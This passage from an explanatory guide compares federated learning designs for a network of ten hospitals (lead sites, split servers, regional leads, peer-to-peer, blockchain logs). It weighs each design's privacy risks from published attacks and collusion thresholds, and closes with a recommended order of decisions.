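If either server fails during a round, the other's total is useless, so the hospitals have to repeat the round. A network can avoid this by using three servers, any two of which can recover the sum, but then any two can also reveal an individual hospital's contribution. The extra reliability is rarely worth that risk. If each server independently works in 99% of rounds, a pair works in about 98%, so the hospitals would have to repeat one or two rounds out of 73.

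### Regional leads and existing trust

Some networks have regional lead sites under a central one. If the ten hospitals were split evenly between two countries, a lead site in each country could average its five updates and send the result to the central lead site. The central site would see only the two averages, so to work out one hospital's update it would need help from that hospital's regional lead or from the other four hospitals in the region. However, each regional lead would see its five hospitals' updates individually unless the region used secure aggregation. If a regional lead vanished, its five hospitals would drop out, and the model would drift towards the other country's patients.

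*WW-FL* (Marx, Wehrle and colleagues, 2023) recommends drawing such regions along legal borders, because courts have repeatedly struck down agreements on sending personal data from Europe to the United States. It also replaces each regional lead with a group of servers. Participants split their training data between these servers, which train the model without any of them seeing the data. A dishonest participant can still supply bad data but cannot tamper with the model's weights. The finished model also stays split, so participants query it through a controlled service and never hold a copy.

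In one test, a round of training a small classifier of handwritten digits took less than five minutes for a group of ten participants. Combining the results of ten groups took less than a second. The prototype assumes that the servers follow the protocol and that a trusted helper supplies random numbers. This design would spare the rural hospital from running a training computer, but if the servers colluded, they would obtain the actual X-rays.

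In *Aligning Federated Learning with Existing Trust Structures in Health Care Systems*, Abdullahi, Raab and colleagues (2023) propose that a network should follow health care's existing trust relationships. Their design is for systems in which patients keep health records on their own devices. Each doctor combines the updates from their own patients and passes on the result, so the researchers running the project never contact the patients. A doctor who already holds a patient's record learns little from that patient's update.

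The proposal has not been tested experimentally, and it expects doctors' practices to run reliable software. Still, its principle is useful to the ten hospitals. If the university hospital already stores the rural hospital's records under a service contract, the rural hospital reveals little more by sending it an update. The private hospitals have no such contract with the university hospital, so the same arrangement would expose them to a new party.

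### The case for removing the lead site

In a peer-to-peer network, each site averages its copy of the model with those of its neighbours, the sites it is connected to. The copies differ at first and gradually converge. No party's role gives it access to every update, and no single party decides which sites count in every average or can stop the whole network by failing.

The best-known medical example is Swarm Learning, which Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2021. Members join through a private blockchain, a shared record that every member keeps a copy of. After each period of local training, the software picks one member to merge the models. In tests on more than 16,400 blood samples and 95,000 chest X-rays, the jointly trained classifiers outperformed those trained at single sites. In 2022, Saldanha and colleagues applied the method to tumour slides from over 5,000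 patients. Their models predicted two genetic features of bowel cancer about as well as models trained on pooled slides.

Swarm Learning replaces the permanent lead site with an elected member that temporarily merges the models. Unless the network adds encryption, that member can read the models it merges, as the lead can in any rotating scheme. The benefits are that no member leads for long and that the network can continue when a member fails.

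### What a neighbour can see

In *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022) argue that removing the server gives its powers to the participants. To attack a hospital's update, a lead site uses the model the hospital started from and the model it sent back. In a peer-to-peer network, a neighbour receives the second model directly. If it is also connected to all of the hospital's other neighbours, it can calculate the first, which is an average of models it has also received. It can then try gradient inversion as a lead site would.

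If all ten hospitals are connected to one another, each hospital sees the other nine hospitals' updates in every round. The private hospitals might have accepted the university hospital as lead site, but in this design they would also see each other's updates.

Using fewer connections creates a different problem, because a hospital with few neighbours averages few models and its copy retains more of its own data. In a line of five sites, the first site's model initially reflects mostly its own data and its neighbour's. Pasquini and colleagues simulated several network layouts with image classifiers and found that membership inference worked better against a neighbour's model than against the shared model in a network with a server. The difference disappeared only once all the copies converged.

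A malicious neighbour can also take over a hospital's model. Suppose the target averages its own weight of 4 with 7 from an honest neighbour and one value from the attacker. To set the target's weight to 100, the attacker sends 289:

$$\frac{4+7+289}{3}=100$$

An attacker can install altered weights that make the target's next update reveal its records. The attack works best when the attacker sees the target's and the other neighbours' models before sending its own, but the previous round's models work almost as well. Limits on incoming changes make the attack harder, but they also make each hospital rely more on its own data, which Pasquini and colleagues found can increase leakage.

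A hospital may not be safe even from sites it never contacts. Suppose A, B and C form a line and have the values 4, 7 and 1. B first sends A its 7. It then averages all three values and sends A the result, 4. If A knows the averaging rule, it can calculate C's value:

$$3\times4-4-7=1$$

*Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning* (El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet, 2024) extends this idea to training, where the values also change from round to round. In a line of 31 participants, an attacker at one end reconstructed recognisable photographs from participants up to 28 steps away. With a small image network and handwritten digits, the attack worked on participants up to 26 steps away.

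The conditions favoured the attacker because each participant had only one record, the model had almost finished training on the photographs, and the training steps were tiny, so the gradients barely changed. Ten hospitals with hundreds of cases each would be much harder to attack. With plain averaging, which sites an attacker can expose depends only on the connections and the averaging weights, so designers can identify those sites before training starts and reject a bad layout.

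### Newer evidence on peer-to-peer networks

In *Re-Evaluating Privacy in Centralized and Decentralized Learning* (2024), Ji, Heusdens and colleagues object that Pasquini and colleagues often compare peer-to-peer networks with an uncompromised server. People consider removing the server because they may not trust it. Ji and colleagues also argue that the earlier study relied on an unreliable type of membership inference.

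They calculated how much one passive attacker learns about the other participants on average, then checked the ranking with gradient inversion among ten participants. From most to least leakage, it was:

1. A central server without secure aggregation
2. Peer-to-peer without secure aggregation
3. Peer-to-peer with secure aggregation
4. A central server with secure aggregation

If each of the ten hospitals exchanges updates with four neighbours, a curious hospital directly receives four of the other nine updates, while a curious lead site receives them all. Those four neighbours are still fully exposed, though, and more parties are in a position to spy. If every party has a 1% chance of being dishonest, a hospital with one lead site faces a 1% chance of a dishonest recipient. The chance rises to about 4% with four neighbours and about 9% with nine. Peer-to-peer exchange therefore makes sense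 for a hospital that distrusts the proposed lead site much more than it distrusts its neighbours, but it does not help a hospital whose main worry is a rival in the network.

The ranking also favours a central server once secure aggregation is available, and later work strengthens that conclusion. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studied networks in which each participant learns only a weighted sum of its neighbours' models. If a participant colludes with all but one of its neighbours, they can subtract their own contributions from the sum and expose the remaining neighbour's model. In a network where each hospital has four neighbours, a hospital and three of its neighbours could do this.

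Colluders can also combine sums from different parts of the network. Each sum mixes the honest participants' models in different proportions, and a code-breaking technique gives the colluders a list of candidates for those proportions. The attack requires at least as many colluders as honest participants in the part of the network under attack. Yu and colleagues tested networks of ten participants, with an average of four neighbours each, using layouts in which the attack might work. With six colluders, the list contained all the correct proportions in 98% of trials. It averaged about 1,500 entries with six colluders and about 18 with eight. Some wrong combinations still produced recognisable images.

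The attack recovers exact updates only in the first round, when everyone starts from the same known model, and colluders may not know which update belongs to whom. It fails if all participants are connected and use equal weights, because every colluder then receives the same sum. Pasquini and colleagues describe another attack that may still work on a fully connected network. Two colluding participants each collect a sum, and one pretends that the target has dropped out. The difference between the sums is the target's model. The hospitals could prevent this by requiring all ten contributions every time, but then a single lost connection would stop the round.

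In *How to Learn Collaboratively*, Sharma, Zhao and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each site connects to at least two servers, called hubs. The site mixes the hubs' models in secret proportions before training, so no hub can control its starting model or know it exactly. In a simulation with 64 sites and five hubs, this design was more accurate than a peer-to-peer network with slightly more connections. Sharma and colleagues did not test it against privacy attacks. Two colluding hubs would know both models in the mixture and might be able to work out the proportions. Each hub also still receives the site's trained model, which it can use to test whether a particular record was in the training data.

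### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain can record who joined, which model each hospital received and what it sent back. Because every member has a copy, one hospital cannot change the record without the others noticing. *Securing Federated Learning With Blockchain in the Medical Field* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reviews 111 papers and lists reliable audit records and automatic rewards among the benefits. It also describes the field as being at an early stage, with unresolved privacy issues and practical barriers.

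A blockchain does not keep updates private or ensure that they are accurate. If the rural hospital reports 4,000 cases instead of 400, the blockchain preserves the false figure. If members store full updates on it, everyone receives a permanent copy that they could attack later. Abdullahi and colleagues point out that permanent records also conflict with data protection law. A network that uses a blockchain should therefore store only hashes and decisions on it. Ten hospitals that already know one another could get most of the benefit from a signed log that each copies after every round.

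### Comparing the designs

The table shows how many parties it takes to expose one of ten hospitals. The figures for secure aggregation are based on a threshold of seven shares, independent identity checks and everyone receiving the same model.

| Design | Who sees individual updates without secure aggregation | Who must collude to expose one hospital | What happens if one party vanishes |
|---|---|---|---|
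| A hospital leads | The lead hospital | The lead alone; with secure aggregation, the lead and six others, or three that break the protocol | Training stops if it is the lead |
| A neutral party leads | The neutral party | The neutral party alone; with secure aggregation, it and seven hospitals, or four that break the protocol | Training stops if it is the neutral party |
| The lead rotates | Each hospital in its turn | As for a hospital that leads | The next hospital takes over |
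| Two servers hold parts | Nobody | Both operators | The round fails if it is a server |
| Regional leads under a central one | Each regional lead, for its own region | The regional lead alone, unless the region hides updates from it | The region drops out if it is a regional lead |
| Peer-to-peer | Each hospital's neighbours | One neighbour; with secure aggregation, as few as two hospitals | The rest continue if they are still connected |

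For the ten hospitals, three designs deserve a closer comparison. Suppose an update again takes up 44 megabytes.

| | University hospital leads, with secure aggregation | University hospital and computing centre each hold part of every update | All ten connected peer-to-peer, with secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Low unless several hospitals help the lead | Low unless the two operators collude | Two hospitals may be enough if the rules allow dropouts |
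| Cost | One server and one connection per hospital | Two servers, an outside contract and two connections per hospital | No central server, but nine connections per hospital |
| Sent by each hospital per round | About 44 megabytes | About 88 megabytes | About 396 megabytes |
| Speed | Hospitals must be online together | Hospitals can send their parts at different times | Ten separate sums per round, and everyone waits for the slowest site |
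| Accountability | One named party, which also has an interest in the model | Two named parties with separate records | Responsibility spread over ten hospitals |

The amount of data hardly matters, since even 396 megabytes takes about half a minute to send over a 100-megabit connection. Staff time matters much more, because the rural hospital's one IT employee would have to maintain nine connections instead of one or two. Rieke and colleagues add that peer-to-peer members have to agree on every protocol in advance and make later changes at the same time. A faulty update at one hospital could therefore delay all ten.

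The two-server design suits these hospitals best because the private hospitals do not have to trust the university hospital alone, and the design requires little of the rural hospital. The university hospital can still contribute its technical skill by writing the training program, which another hospital would review.

Several facts would change this choice:

- **No money for a second operator.** The university hospital should lead with secure aggregation, and another hospital should control membership.
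- **A plan to sell the model.** If the university hospital and the computing centre would share the profits, they have a reason to collude, and the network needs a different second operator.
- **A ban on sending updates abroad.** Regional leads become necessary if the hospitals are in different countries.
- **No operator that everyone accepts.** Peer-to-peer exchange is then an option, but each hospital should add its own noise, and the network should require all ten contributions in every round.
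- **Only three hospitals left.** Hiding individual updates would then protect the other two much less, because the university hospital could subtract its own.

If all ten hospitals have worked together for years under an enforceable agreement, they may reasonably choose the simplest design and let the university hospital lead. They should still use secure aggregation to protect against intruders and carelessness.

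### An order of decisions

1. **Decide who may lead.** Each hospital names the parties it would not allow to see its update, and gives the reason. The network then rules out any operator that cannot keep a server secure or that a single member controls. If one candidate remains acceptable to everyone, one lead site may be enough.

2. **Split the powers that would be dangerous together.** Membership should come first, because of the risk of fake participants. Next comes the release of the final model, which should require the approval of hospitals that did not compute the last average. The network should split the updates between servers if it can find two independent operators.

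3. **Add safeguards for the powers that remain.** For each one, the hospitals write down how many parties would have to collude to misuse it and who would notice. If one party could do so unnoticed, they add hidden updates, local noise, protected hardware or outside verification, and test it before using real records. The agreement should also name a replacement for every operator.

4. **Set the dates and events that trigger a review.** Once a year is a reasonable minimum. The hospitals should also review the design when an operator changes owner or loses key staff, when two members merge, when membership falls below the agreed minimum, or when researchers publish an attack that fewer parties can carry out. If the two private hospitals merge, for example, they count as one party from that day, and the network has to recalculate every collusion threshold before the next round.
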